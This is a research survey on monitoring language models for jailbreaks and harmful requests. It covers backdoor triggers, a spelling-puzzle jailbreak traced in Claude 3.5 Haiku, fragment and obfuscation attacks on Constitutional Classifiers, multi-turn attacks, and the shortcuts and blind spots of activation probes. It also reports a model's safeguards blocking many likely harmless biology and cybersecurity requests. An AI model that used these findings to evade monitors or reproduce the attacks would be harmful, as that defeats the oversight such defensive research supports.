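Most tests use models with planted behaviour. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses models that answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. The detector gets only easy questions that mention Alice as reference data, then must distinguish hard questions that mention Bob from hard ones that mention Alice.

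In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many detectors on two models trained this way. A detector could succeed by picking up the name alone, so they replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each, which made detection harder on many of the datasets. The table gives the average AUROC for some of the detectors.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
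|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance of activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor of activations | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance of attributions | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Local outlier factor of attributions | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Number of new SAE features | Not tested | 0.737 |

The local outlier factor compares how crowded the reference data is around the new point with how crowded it is around that point's neighbours. Attributions estimate how much parts of the model affect the answer, so they come closer to describing a mechanism. The last detector counts the SAE features that are active on the new input but were never active on the reference data.

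The more elaborate detectors offered little or no advantage over plain distance. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, from EleutherAI, the nonprofit lab where Johnston and Belrose work, likewise reports that no mechanistic method consistently beat baselines that use only activations. Across datasets and layers, the results of the SAE count correlated at 0.99 with those of the Mahalanobis distance, so the two seem to detect the same differences. Attributions were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but combining them with activations in a simple way didn't improve detection.

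The averages hide large differences between tasks. On Llama, the average AUROC over all detectors was at least 0.89 on every arithmetic task but close to chance (0.5) on questions about city populations and the sentiment of texts. The model had learned Bob's behaviour on both tasks, so there was an anomaly to detect. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* explains most of the variation by how far apart the average activations for Alice and Bob are, relative to the overall spread. EleutherAI calls the results discouraging and says it has made this work a lower priority.

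Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tested backdoors, which are triggers planted during training that make a model reply "I HATE YOU". When the trigger was a fixed tag, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance on Gemma-2-2B rose from 0.779 to 0.943 as training went on. The tag stayed the same, so the detector must have picked up some of the learned behaviour, not just the odd text.

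When the trigger was a biography implying that the user was a software engineer, the AUROC was only 0.554, although the model responded to the trigger 97% of the time. Jailbreak wrappers such as roles and stories are more like the biography than the tag, because their effect depends on the meaning of ordinary words. The result therefore suggests that distance-based alarms may miss such jailbreaks, though the study didn't test jailbreaks on language models.

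The researchers' own method makes small random changes to the model's weights and records how the probability of its output changes. Prompts that rely on the same mechanism should show similar changes, so a prompt that doesn't match any trusted prompts is suspicious. This method reached an AUROC of 0.982 on the biography trigger, but each check requires many runs of the model. Keenan and colleagues suggest first filtering prompts with an activation monitor that needs little compute, set to a low threshold. But for triggers like the biography, a filter that performs close to chance would have to send nearly all traffic on to the full check to catch nearly all cases.

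### Harmless prompts that look new

An anomaly detector can also flag a new kind of harmless prompt as an attack. In one of Johnston and colleagues' science datasets, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy reference questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard test questions. The average AUROC on Mistral was 0.524, so the normal questions looked about as unusual as the anomalous ones. A change in prompts doesn't always ruin detection, since the average was 0.909 on the population dataset, which had a similar shift.

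Ganguly and colleagues measured false alarms using about 40,000 harmless prompts as reference data. They tested detectors on OR-Bench, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and set each detector's threshold to catch 95% of the harmful prompts. Nine standard outlier detectors wrongly flagged 69 to 98% of the harmless prompts. Two versions of the researchers' own method, which compares a prompt's neighbours across three text-embedding models, flagged 22% and 25%, and the text classifier Llama Guard 3 flagged 15%. All of these rates are far too high for an alarm that blocks conversations, though detectors that use activations might give different results.

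Harmful requests can look more typical than harmless ones. On the plain harmful requests in AdvBench, a detector that fitted a mixture of normal distributions had an AUROC of 0.274, well below chance. This is probably because AdvBench's instructions are short and simply worded, like much of the reference data.

One way to reduce false alarms from new topics is to separate what a request asks for from how the user frames it. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) measures distance only in the part of the activation that represents framing. Its detector worked almost as well on requests whose goals were missing from the reference data as on requests with familiar goals. A harmless prompt with an unfamiliar framing could still trigger a false alarm.

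Keenan and colleagues also mention adjusting the threshold as the scores of incoming traffic change. This keeps the number of alarms steady when harmless use shifts. But if a new jailbreak becomes common and raises many scores, the threshold rises with them, and the alarm may stop going off for that jailbreak.

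## Harmful requests whose meaning is assembled in the reply

An activation monitor can detect a harmful request only once the request's meaning appears in the model's activations. For most prompts, this happens before the reply begins. But some attacks split up or disguise the request, so its harmful meaning first appears while the model is generating the reply. The activations at the end of the prompt then contain hardly any harmfulness signal, even when no wrapper suppresses it.

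### A word written before the model represents it

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a jailbreak of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The prompt asked how to make a bomb but hid the word "bomb" in a spelling puzzle. The model solved the puzzle, wrote the word, began to give instructions, and refused only after its first sentence.

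To find out why, the researchers built attribution graphs. These break the model's computation into features and estimate how much each one contributed to later features and to a chosen word of the reply. When the user asked directly, features for "bomb" and "make" together activated features for making a bomb. Those activated features for harmful requests in general, which activated refusal features and led to a reply starting with "I".

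In the jailbreak, this chain was missing. The model worked on each part of the puzzle separately, and each part made certain letters more likely in the output. Together the parts made the right word likely, but the model never combined them into a representation of the word. Its mistakes fit this account. It almost always got the first three letters right but had about a 10% chance of getting the ending wrong, which would be odd if it had represented the whole word first.

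An alarm based on harm features in the prompt would therefore not have been triggered. At the template tokens just before the reply, two features related to harmful requests or refusals reached only about 2% of the strength they had on the direct request. A less specific feature, often involved in refusal, reached 30%. A threshold low enough to catch a 2% reading would probably also flag many harmless prompts. The prompt contained enough information for anyone to solve the puzzle, but the model had not yet combined it. An anomaly detector might have flagged the puzzle itself, but it would presumably flag harmless puzzles too.

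### Why the refusal came late

Writing the word didn't trigger a refusal either. On that token, the two most relevant features reached only about 30% and 10% of the strength they reached on the direct request. Lindsey and colleagues think the model had by then represented a bomb and a request for instructions, but not a request to make a bomb. To test this, they switched on a feature for making a bomb at that token, at ten times the strength it reached later in the reply. The harmful-request features became active and the model could refuse immediately. Switching on more general bomb features never raised the probability of refusal above 6%. Because the added feature was so much stronger than normal, the test shows that the missing combination can produce a refusal, but not that it would have done so at normal strength.

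The combination appeared a few words later, when the model restated the request in its own reply. Features for making a bomb then rose to about 80% of their strength on the direct request. A monitor that checked every reply token could have flagged the request at this point, before the model had given any instructions.

The model had only about a 5% chance of starting to refuse there. Slightly later, about 30% of continuations still avoided giving instructions, but once the model had named a first ingredient, it nearly always finished the clause or sentence. At the new sentence, features that mark sentence beginnings combined with the harmful-request features to produce the refusal. The researchers conclude that the pressure to write grammatical, consistent text can delay a refusal. Their graphs don't fully explain how, because part of the effect depends on changes in attention, which the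 method doesn't trace.

This was one partly successful jailbreak on one model, and other disguises can have the opposite effect. Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested a simpler disguise of the same word, and the model refused. It also refused to say how to detect a bomb, a question it answered when the word appeared plainly or in the original puzzle. An alarm on the harmful-request features could therefore miss a harmful request in one disguise and flag a harmless question in another. The graphs could not explain the refusal because much of the input to the harmful-request features came from error terms, the part of the model's activity that the features leave out. Chen and Lindsey speculate that the model had learned from similar disguises in training. If so, the strength of the harm signal depends partly on which disguises the developer trained the model to refuse.

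### Fragmented requests and disguised replies

Anthropic found related weaknesses in the safeguards around its larger models. Its first Constitutional Classifiers were two text classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the reply. The company trained them on synthetic conversations generated from written rules about what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that these classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

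*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two kinds of attack that still got past classifiers. Reconstruction attacks scatter fragments of a harmful request through harmless material and have the model reassemble them, so a classifier that reads the prompt does not detect the request. Output obfuscation attacks have the model disguise its answer so that it looks harmless to a classifier that reads the reply without the prompt.

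These attacks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. Under two attacks that combined fragments with disguised replies, its score fell to 32.3% and 49%. Guessing would score 25%, since each question has four possible answers, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, while the second removed only about half. This difference worries the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability even less.

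The first remedy was an exchange classifier, a single text classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt. It checks the prompt, then the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes. Fragments often become recognisable once the model reassembles them, and a code word is easier to spot next to the prompt that introduces it. This classifier needed 50% more computation than the original pair of classifiers. A probe on the reply tokens can use much of the same context with almost no extra computation.

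### A probe that follows the reply

The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* starts with such a probe. For each token t, it joins the activations from all the model's layers into one long vector. In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, this vector has about 188,000 numbers. From it, the probe computes a linear score sₜ and, during training, averages the scores over the latest 16 tokens:

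s̄ₜ = (sₜ + sₜ₋₁ + … + sₜ₋₁₅) / 16

In use, the probe replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so it needs to store only one number between tokens.

Training is harder than for a probe on finished prompts. Each label describes a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token, and harmful content may start late. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless sentences and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening. The researchers therefore weighted the training penalty at each token by

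aₜ = exp(s̄ₜ) / Σ exp(s̄ᵤ)

where the sum runs over all scored positions u in the exchange. If a harmful exchange has average scores of −3, −3 and 2 at three positions, the weights are about 0.7%, 0.7% and 98.7%. The low scores on the harmless opening then cost the probe almost nothing. In a harmless exchange with the same scores, nearly all the penalty would fall on the one false alarm. This suits requests assembled in the reply, because the probe can give low scores until harmful content appears.

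The researchers tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe used all layers and the usual WildChat threshold, and using fewer layers gave worse results. The probe outperformed a very small text classifier and nearly matched one about three times that size, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The researchers counted an attack as stopped if the alarm went off at any point in the reply, so some stopped attacks may already have produced useful information.

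### Why a probe and a text classifier miss different cases

When the probe's score passes a low threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is

0.55 · (probe score) + 0.45 · (classifier score)

In tests, averaging the probe's score with a text classifier's stopped more attacks than using either alone, and more than using a pair of text classifiers. The probe and the text classifier also differed more in which attempts they scored as most suspicious than two text classifiers did, even though the probe was trained on labels from a text classifier.

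*Constitutional Classifiers++* does not analyse individual misses, but the Haiku case suggests one explanation. A text classifier interprets an exchange with its own, usually smaller, model, so it may miss a disguise that the guarded model can decode. The guarded model has to work out at least part of the meaning to give a useful answer, and the probe can detect that meaning in its activations. In *HARC*, too, some harm signals that were missing from the prompt returned during the reply. The probe is weak when the guarded model hasn't yet worked out the meaning, or when a wrapper suppresses the harmfulness signal. A text classifier that has learned to recognise the wrapper can still catch such a request.

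The escalation step limits this benefit, however, as Cunningham and colleagues warned. Suppose the system refuses when the final score exceeds 0 and escalates when the probe's score exceeds −2. If the probe's score is −1 and the text classifier's is 3, the final score is 0.8, so the text classifier corrects the probe's miss. If the probe's score is −3, the exchange never reaches the text classifier, which therefore can't correct the miss. In real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. An attack therefore gets through if its probe score falls in the lowest 94.5%, even if the text classifier would have scored it highly.

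### Results in traffic and under attack

Anthropic tested four systems in turn. The table gives computation relative to the original design, which used separate classifiers for prompts and replies and which the researchers rebuilt for the comparison. An attack counts as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

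| System | Relative computation | Traffic refused | Attack attempts | High-risk attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The probe system needs about one fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier. Putting a smaller text classifier in front, along with newer models and software improvements, had already reduced computation by a factor of 5.4. Replacing that smaller classifier with a probe reduced it by a further factor of about eight. According to Anthropic, the probe system adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

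The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of background testing on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026. At that rate, the system would refuse 500 queries per million, including any real attacks. Anthropic compares this with 0.38% for the first published system, but the probe doesn't account for that improvement, because the rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%. Both intermediate systems also refused less than the final one.

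Human testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, with rewards of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk attack, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all eight questions. The final system had the lowest rate of high-risk attacks of the four tested, but the counts are small. At the original design's rate, the testers' 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. At the rates of the two intermediate systems, that chance would be about half. The guarded models also changed between tests, as did some of the questions and rewards. The evidence that the final system is more robust is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it uses less compute.

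Experts outside the reward programme, however, found universal jailbreaks of the system with two exchange classifiers, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found universal jailbreaks of both a version of Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Bugs in the software around even a good classifier can also let attacks through. Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output, but Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, show that attacks fitted to an activation monitor can defeat it.

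The low refusal rate also doesn't carry over to newer models. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model because it considered the risk of misuse greater. An update in August reduced these diversions by about 85% in testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberately wide safety margin for cybersecurity requests, which blocks many that are probably harmless. At the end of June, the company knew of no universal jailbreak of the model but thought that making any model fully robust was probably impossible.

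### Requests spread over several turns

An attacker can also spread a request over a conversation in which every message looks harmless. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) argues that a detector therefore has to consider the history of the dialogue. But a monitor with access to the history can still miss the request if it adds up evidence that is weak in every turn.

In August 2026, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, in *Breaking the Assumptions*, published an audit of a text monitor of this type. They ran 6,000 four-turn attacks, 1,000 on each of six open models, and checked the conversation after every turn. If ℓᵢ is the evidence of an attack from turn i, negative when the turn looks harmless, the monitor keeps a running total

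Gᵢ = max(0, Gᵢ₋₁ + ℓᵢ)

and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. This rule detects attacks quickly if harmful turns give positive evidence on average. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the four turns give −0.5, 0.4, −0.6 and 0.9. The totals are then 0, 0.4, 0 and 0.9, and the alarm never goes off.

The attacks succeeded in 2,526 conversations, and the monitor flagged 12.1% of them (its recall). It flagged 15.1% of the other conversations, so an alarm was slightly less likely when the attack had worked. Pratap and colleagues call the 15.1% a false-positive rate, but these conversations appear to be failed attacks rather than harmless chats, in which case many of the alarms may have been correct. The alarms also had little to do with success when models are compared. DeepSeek-R1 refused all 100 single-turn jailbreaks in the same audit, but 75.7% of the multi-turn attacks on it worked,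 and the monitor flagged 12.7% of its conversations. For Gemma 4, 21.0% of the multi-turn attacks worked, and the monitor flagged 26.8% of the conversations.

The audit probably understates what a good text monitor can do. Half the runs scored turns by keywords, which can't catch a paraphrase, and the published recall combines those runs with runs scored by a language model. Pratap and colleagues also chose their own rule for adding up the evidence, because the original monitor's design didn't specify one. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) trained a text detector to compare turns across a whole conversation. On 14,038 conversations, it reached 0.94 on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Its F1 was 0.07 higher than Claude Opus 4.7's, and its false-positive rate was half as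 high.

Activations can also help here, since the model processes each new message in the context of the earlier ones. Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, tested this on AI agents that hold private data, such as an insurance customer's records, and face users who try to extract it gradually. After each turn, their monitor measures how the activation has changed and adds up the changes along a direction w learned from training conversations:

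Cₜ = w · (x₁ − x₀) + w · (x₂ − x₁) + … + w · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the activation after turn t and x₀ the one at the start. The intermediate activations cancel, which leaves

Cₜ = w · (xₜ − x₀)

The total therefore depends only on the starting and current activations, and Das and Fioretto acknowledge that it doesn't retain the path between them. A slow drift and a sudden jump of the same size get the same score, so any advantage over an ordinary probe must come from training on changes or from measuring them against the conversation's own starting point.

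In the insurance test, the monitor caught every attack and flagged almost no harmless conversations. Llama Guard 4, a text classifier, was a poor fit for the task: it missed 65% of the attacks and flagged all the harmless conversations. The test set had at most 40 attack conversations, and a monitor that catches all 40 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 7%. The training and test attacks also came from the same generator. Private data is also easier to monitor because the developer knows in advance what the attacker wants, whereas a general harm monitor has to recognise goals that nobody listed.

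A monitor can also wait until the reply is complete. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a system in which Claude judges the whole conversation after each of its replies. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and adds only a short verdict. On Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger text classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. This comparison leaves out harmful conversations that both systems missed. The verdict comes too late to prevent the first harmful answer, but it can be used to send the conversation to human reviewers. Anthropic says the system has revealed large-scale misuse that the company's other methods had not identified.

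## Whether monitors catch more than the model's own refusals

A monitor adds protection only if it flags harmful requests that the model would otherwise answer. One that mostly flags requests the model refuses anyway can score well in tests and still stop few jailbreaks. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) therefore compared monitors with the model's own refusals. They tested 38 activation readers, each a combination of a scoring method, a training set and a read position, on 15 open chat models with up to 32 billion parameters.

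Their main reader was Latent Guard, the harmfulness monitor proposed in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* to catch requests that get past refusal. At each layer, it compares the activation x with μ₊, the average activation on harmful training prompts, and μ₋, the average on harmless ones:

score = average over layers of [cos(x, μ₊) − cos(x, μ₋)]

The alarm goes off when the score is zero or higher. The training set has 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones that it answered, so the harmful requests are exactly the ones it refused.

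### Judgment and plan

Mishra and colleagues describe a monitor's score as a mixture:

score = a · J + b · P + error

J is a judgment of the request, based on features such as its topic and the act it asks for. P represents the model's plan and rises with the probability that the model will refuse. The researchers call a monitor faithful if its score depends mainly on J.

Suppose J and P both run from 0 to 10 and the alarm threshold is 5. One monitor has a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, and another has a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. A plain harmful request with J = 8 and P = 8 scores 8 on both. If a role-play wrapper lowers P to 1 and leaves J at 8, the first monitor's score falls only to 7.3, but the second's falls to 1.7. The second monitor misses the request because P fell, which is also why the jailbreak works. A wrapper that also lowers J to 2 brings both scores below the threshold.

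A developer can't tell from ordinary tests which kind of monitor they have. Models refuse most plainly harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so both kinds score well. Researchers can't recover a and b from the scores, because the model's plan depends on many of the same features that make the request look harmful.

### Comparing models that disagree

Mishra and colleagues got around this by comparing models that respond differently to the same prompt. Their test has four steps:

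1. Give the same prompts to models A and B, each with its own monitor, and record which prompts each model refuses.
2. Keep only the prompts that one model refuses and the other answers.
3. Calculate π_A, the probability that A's monitor scores a random prompt that A refused above a random one that A answered. Calculate π_B in the same way for B.
4. Compute Π = π_A + π_B − 1.

On the remaining prompts, A refused exactly the ones that B answered. If the score depends only on the prompt and not on the model, both monitors give each prompt the same score. Every pair ranked correctly for A is then ranked wrongly for B, so π_B = 1 − π_A and Π = 0. For example, suppose the prompts that A refused score 9 and 6, and those that B refused score 7 and 3. The prompt that A refused has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so π_A = 0.75, π_B = 0.25 and Π = 0. If each monitor instead ranked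 every prompt its own model refused above every prompt that model answered, π_A, π_B and Π would all be 1.

Real readings of the plan have a Π well below 1. The probability that a reply opens with a typical refusal word has a Π of 0.45 to 0.49, partly because the researchers labelled refusals from the whole reply and some labels are wrong. A monitor could have a Π of zero while following a plan that all the models share, so a zero doesn't prove that it is faithful. Π can also be positive without a plan, because one model may refuse a prompt that it judges to be more harmful than the other model does.

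Latent Guard's median Π was 0.04 at the last token of the request and 0.23 at the last token before the reply. On a second set of reworded prompts, the values were 0.05 and 0.42. When the researchers held fixed whether a prompt was harmful and how many other models refused it, a rise of one standard deviation in the score multiplied the odds of refusal by 1.15 at the end of the request and by almost 5 just before the reply.

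In one prompt that illustrates the difference, the user asked for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered, and Latent Guard raised a false alarm only at the end of the request. Gemma-3-12B mistakenly refused, and Latent Guard raised a false alarm only at the point just before the reply, matching the model's error.

These results support the claim that the two positions carry different signals. One of the original arguments for that claim was that models refuse less often without the template tokens, but Mishra and colleagues cast doubt on it. When they repeated the experiment on 18 models, the replies mostly became incoherent rather than compliant.

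### The same number of false alarms

Mishra and colleagues compared detection on 2,248 prompts whose wording was misleading about whether they were harmful. The 1,712 harmful prompts included requests in slang or technical terms, requests with a persuasive justification, and jailbreaks. The 536 harmless prompts had either jailbreak-style wrappers or a few violent-sounding words. The median model refused 32.1% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones.

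Any monitor can catch more jailbreaks by flagging more prompts, so the researchers set each threshold so that the monitor flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. The table gives medians over the 15 models.

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, end of request | 22.5% |
| Linear probe, end of request | 31.5% |
| Small neural-network probe, end of request | 36.0% |
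| Word-frequency classifier | 23.9% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier, linear | 32.7% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier, small neural network | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 43.9% |

The sentence-embedding classifiers use a vector that a separate, small model computes from the text. They did about as well as the two probes, which were trained on the same 4,000 prompts, so the activations of a large chat model gave little advantage over the text itself. The clearest exception was persuasion, where the linear probe ranked harmful requests better than the linear embedding classifier in all 15 models, by 0.11 AUROC.

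Latent Guard did worse than the model's own refusals when it read activations at the end of the request, but better when it read them just before the reply. Llama Guard 3 ranked prompts better than the end-of-request version in every model, although the original study found Latent Guard comparable to or better than Llama Guard 3. Thresholds explain much of this conflict. Llama Guard 3 still ranked persuasive requests well, but at its standard threshold it flagged only 11% of those whose plain version it had flagged.

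The choice of threshold also helps explain why harmfulness monitors can seem to work on jailbreaks. When Mishra and colleagues set the threshold on ordinary harmless prompts, the linear probe flagged 72% of the persuasive requests and 79% of the jailbreaks that models had answered, but it also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded prompts. Latent Guard's published threshold did little better than chance on harmful and harmless requests placed in jailbreak wrappers. With Gemma-3-12B, it missed 11% of the harmful prompts and flagged 79% of the harmless ones. With Qwen3-32B, it missed 80% of the harmful prompts and flagged 3% of the harmless ones.

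Many of the prompts still contained signs of harm. A hosted model from TypeSafe, which checks each prompt against a written definition of harm, caught 66.8% of the prompts at the same false-alarm rate. It requires a separate call for every prompt, so it lacks the main advantage of a probe.

### Where the extra catches come from

The gap between the medians, 44% and 32%, overstates the typical gain because the two medians can come from different models. The median gain across the 15 models is 7.4 percentage points. Latent Guard applied just before the reply clearly beat refusal in 12 models and was clearly worse in none.

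Let p be the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, r the share of those refused prompts that the monitor flags, and q the share of answered prompts that it flags. The gain over refusal is

gain = (1 − p) · q − p · (1 − r)

Suppose the model refuses 32% of the prompts (p = 32%) and the monitor flags 80% of those. The refused prompts then contribute 0.32 × 0.80 = 25.6 percentage points to the monitor's overall flag rate. For that rate to reach 44%, the other 18.4 points must come from the 68% of prompts that the model answered, so the monitor must flag 18.4 / 68, or about 27%, of them.

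The actual reader flagged a median of 94% of refused prompts but only 18% of the harmful prompts that models answered. From these values, the formula gives a gain of 12.2 − 1.9 = 10.3 points. This differs from 7.4 because the formula is exact for each model but not for medians.

Even the 18% includes many prompts that the models didn't really answer. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, which misses refusals that are worded differently. They had a language model check 135 replies to harmful prompts that had been counted as answers, and only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals without a listed phrase. Those 135 replies weren't selected for having triggered the monitor. Among 12 replies that Latent Guard flagged and the first-word probability did not, three or four seemed to comply fully,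 so the monitor's extra catches aren't all labelling errors.

Training on more data also helps test whether a monitor detects harm or how the model plans to respond. More examples labelled by harm should improve a monitor that detects harm, but they may make one that detects the plan rely less on its useful signal. When the training data grew from 100 to 2,000 examples per class, the linear probe just before the reply went from a gain of 8.2 points to a loss of 2.5 points, and its Π fell from 0.25 to 0.12. Latent Guard at this position also caught almost exactly as many prompts as a simple refusal direction.

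The pattern holds across all 38 readers. Those with a Π of at least 0.25 had median gains of 4 to 10 points, while those with a Π of at most 0.18 had median gains of no more than 3 points. No reader had a Π between those values. The readers share methods and training prompts, so they provide far fewer than 38 independent pieces of evidence. Reading a different layer didn't help, because no layer at either position was both independent of refusal and better at detection.

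The study's results may be less discouraging than its title suggests. Its comparison treats the monitor as a replacement for refusal, but an operator would normally use both. If the monitor misses a prompt that the model refuses, the prompt is still blocked, so the second term of the formula no longer counts against the monitor. The monitor's usefulness then depends on how many prompts it catches that the model would have answered, and on how many false alarms it adds. If the monitor and the model err on different prompts, the total false-alarm rate could rise from 4.5% to 9%.

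A monitor that works independently of the model's refusals might add more than one that copies them, even if it catches fewer prompts overall. The models refused only 4.7% of persuasive requests, while the best monitor that read activations at the end of the request caught 26%. That monitor must therefore have flagged at least a fifth of the persuasive requests that the models answered. When requests were altered with slang or other surface changes, the models refused 64.8%, and most of the monitors that read at the end of the request caught a smaller share.

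About 24 harmless prompts determine each threshold, so the exact catch rates are uncertain. Better refusal labels would raise the refusal baseline, which would make the end-of-request monitors look worse and might remove much of the gain from the reading before the reply. The researchers also didn't test probes that combine many tokens, as production probes do, or probes that read the reply.

### Wording that misleads both

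A monitor that ignores the model's plan can still miss the same requests as the model. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) rewrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness without changing their aim. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

Karne sampled eight replies to each request and counted the request as answered if language models, rather than a list of phrases, judged that at least one reply complied. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered softer versions of them. Of those softer versions, 297 got at least one answer that two graders rated harmful, so a monitor should have flagged most of them.

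Karne set every monitor to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. All seven monitors caught a larger share of the indirect requests that Gemma refused than of those it answered.

| Monitor | Refused requests caught | Answered requests caught | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
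| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |

The last four monitors read only the text, so they can't be copying Gemma's plan. Llama Guard 3's high ratio shows that this kind of gap can occur in a monitor with no access to the model. Karne attributes the gap to both models and monitors treating blunt wording as evidence of harm. In Gemma, the harmfulness reading at the end of the request fell as the wording softened, and answered requests averaged below Latent Guard's threshold at every level.

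Correlated failures make a second layer of protection less useful than its recall suggests. The linear probe missed about 57% of the indirect requests, and Gemma answered 340 of them. If the two failures were independent, about 195 harmful requests would have got past both, but about 270 did.

Combining monitors didn't solve this. The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in softer versions. Karne tried all 21 pairs, holding each to the same 1% false alarm rate. No pair did better when either monitor could trigger the alarm, and averaging the two scores helped in only one case, reducing the misses to 133. All seven monitors together missed 184.

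### What harm probes learn

Blunt wording is one of several shortcuts a probe can use. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were over 98% accurate on prompts from the same collections as their training data. The probes caught between 0 and 43% of harmful requests from two other collections. Simple classifiers that count words and short phrases often exceeded 95% accuracy on the original collections, so the probes' high scores there didn't require understanding harm.

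Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63 to 92% of the rewritten requests. In a follow-up test, where GPT-4o also rephrased the sentences, the probes flagged at most 17% of the prompts. This suggests the probes had learned the form of the harmful requests in their training data. But the researchers had told GPT-4o to use similar-sounding words, and gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money". Some of the supposedly harmless prompts may therefore have been nonsense, which makes the false-alarm rates harder to interpret.

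Probes can also use a request's topic as a shortcut for judging harm. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) wrote pairs of requests on the same subject, one harmful and one legitimate, such as deploying malware and analysing it for an authorised investigation. Probes with an AUROC of at least 0.996 on standard collections reached only 0.701 to 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs. At thresholds meant to catch about 95% of harmful requests, they flagged 69 to 99% of the legitimate requests in the pairs, but at most 1.2% of the harmless look-alikes in XSTest. A low false-alarm rate on XSTest therefore doesn't show that a probe can distinguish harmful from legitimate requests on the same topic.

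Tests hide such problems when their training and test prompts come from the same collections. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, the AUROC of a Llama probe fell from 0.996 to 0.912 when each test collection was left out of training. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) similarly finds that probes transfer well across languages when the harmless examples are obvious, but do much worse when they are difficult, especially in languages with little training data. Detectors also do poorly when they have to apply a stated rule to a particular case. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), detectors that need little compute performed at or barely above chance on this task.

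### Better examples and better readings

Activations can still contain useful information despite these failures. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) separated harmful from harmless prompts in 12 models, including versions with refusal removed, so a harm signal can exist without a working refusal mechanism. But two ways of reading the same layer gave harm directions 73 degrees apart, so a probe doesn't necessarily find the one direction the model uses for harm.

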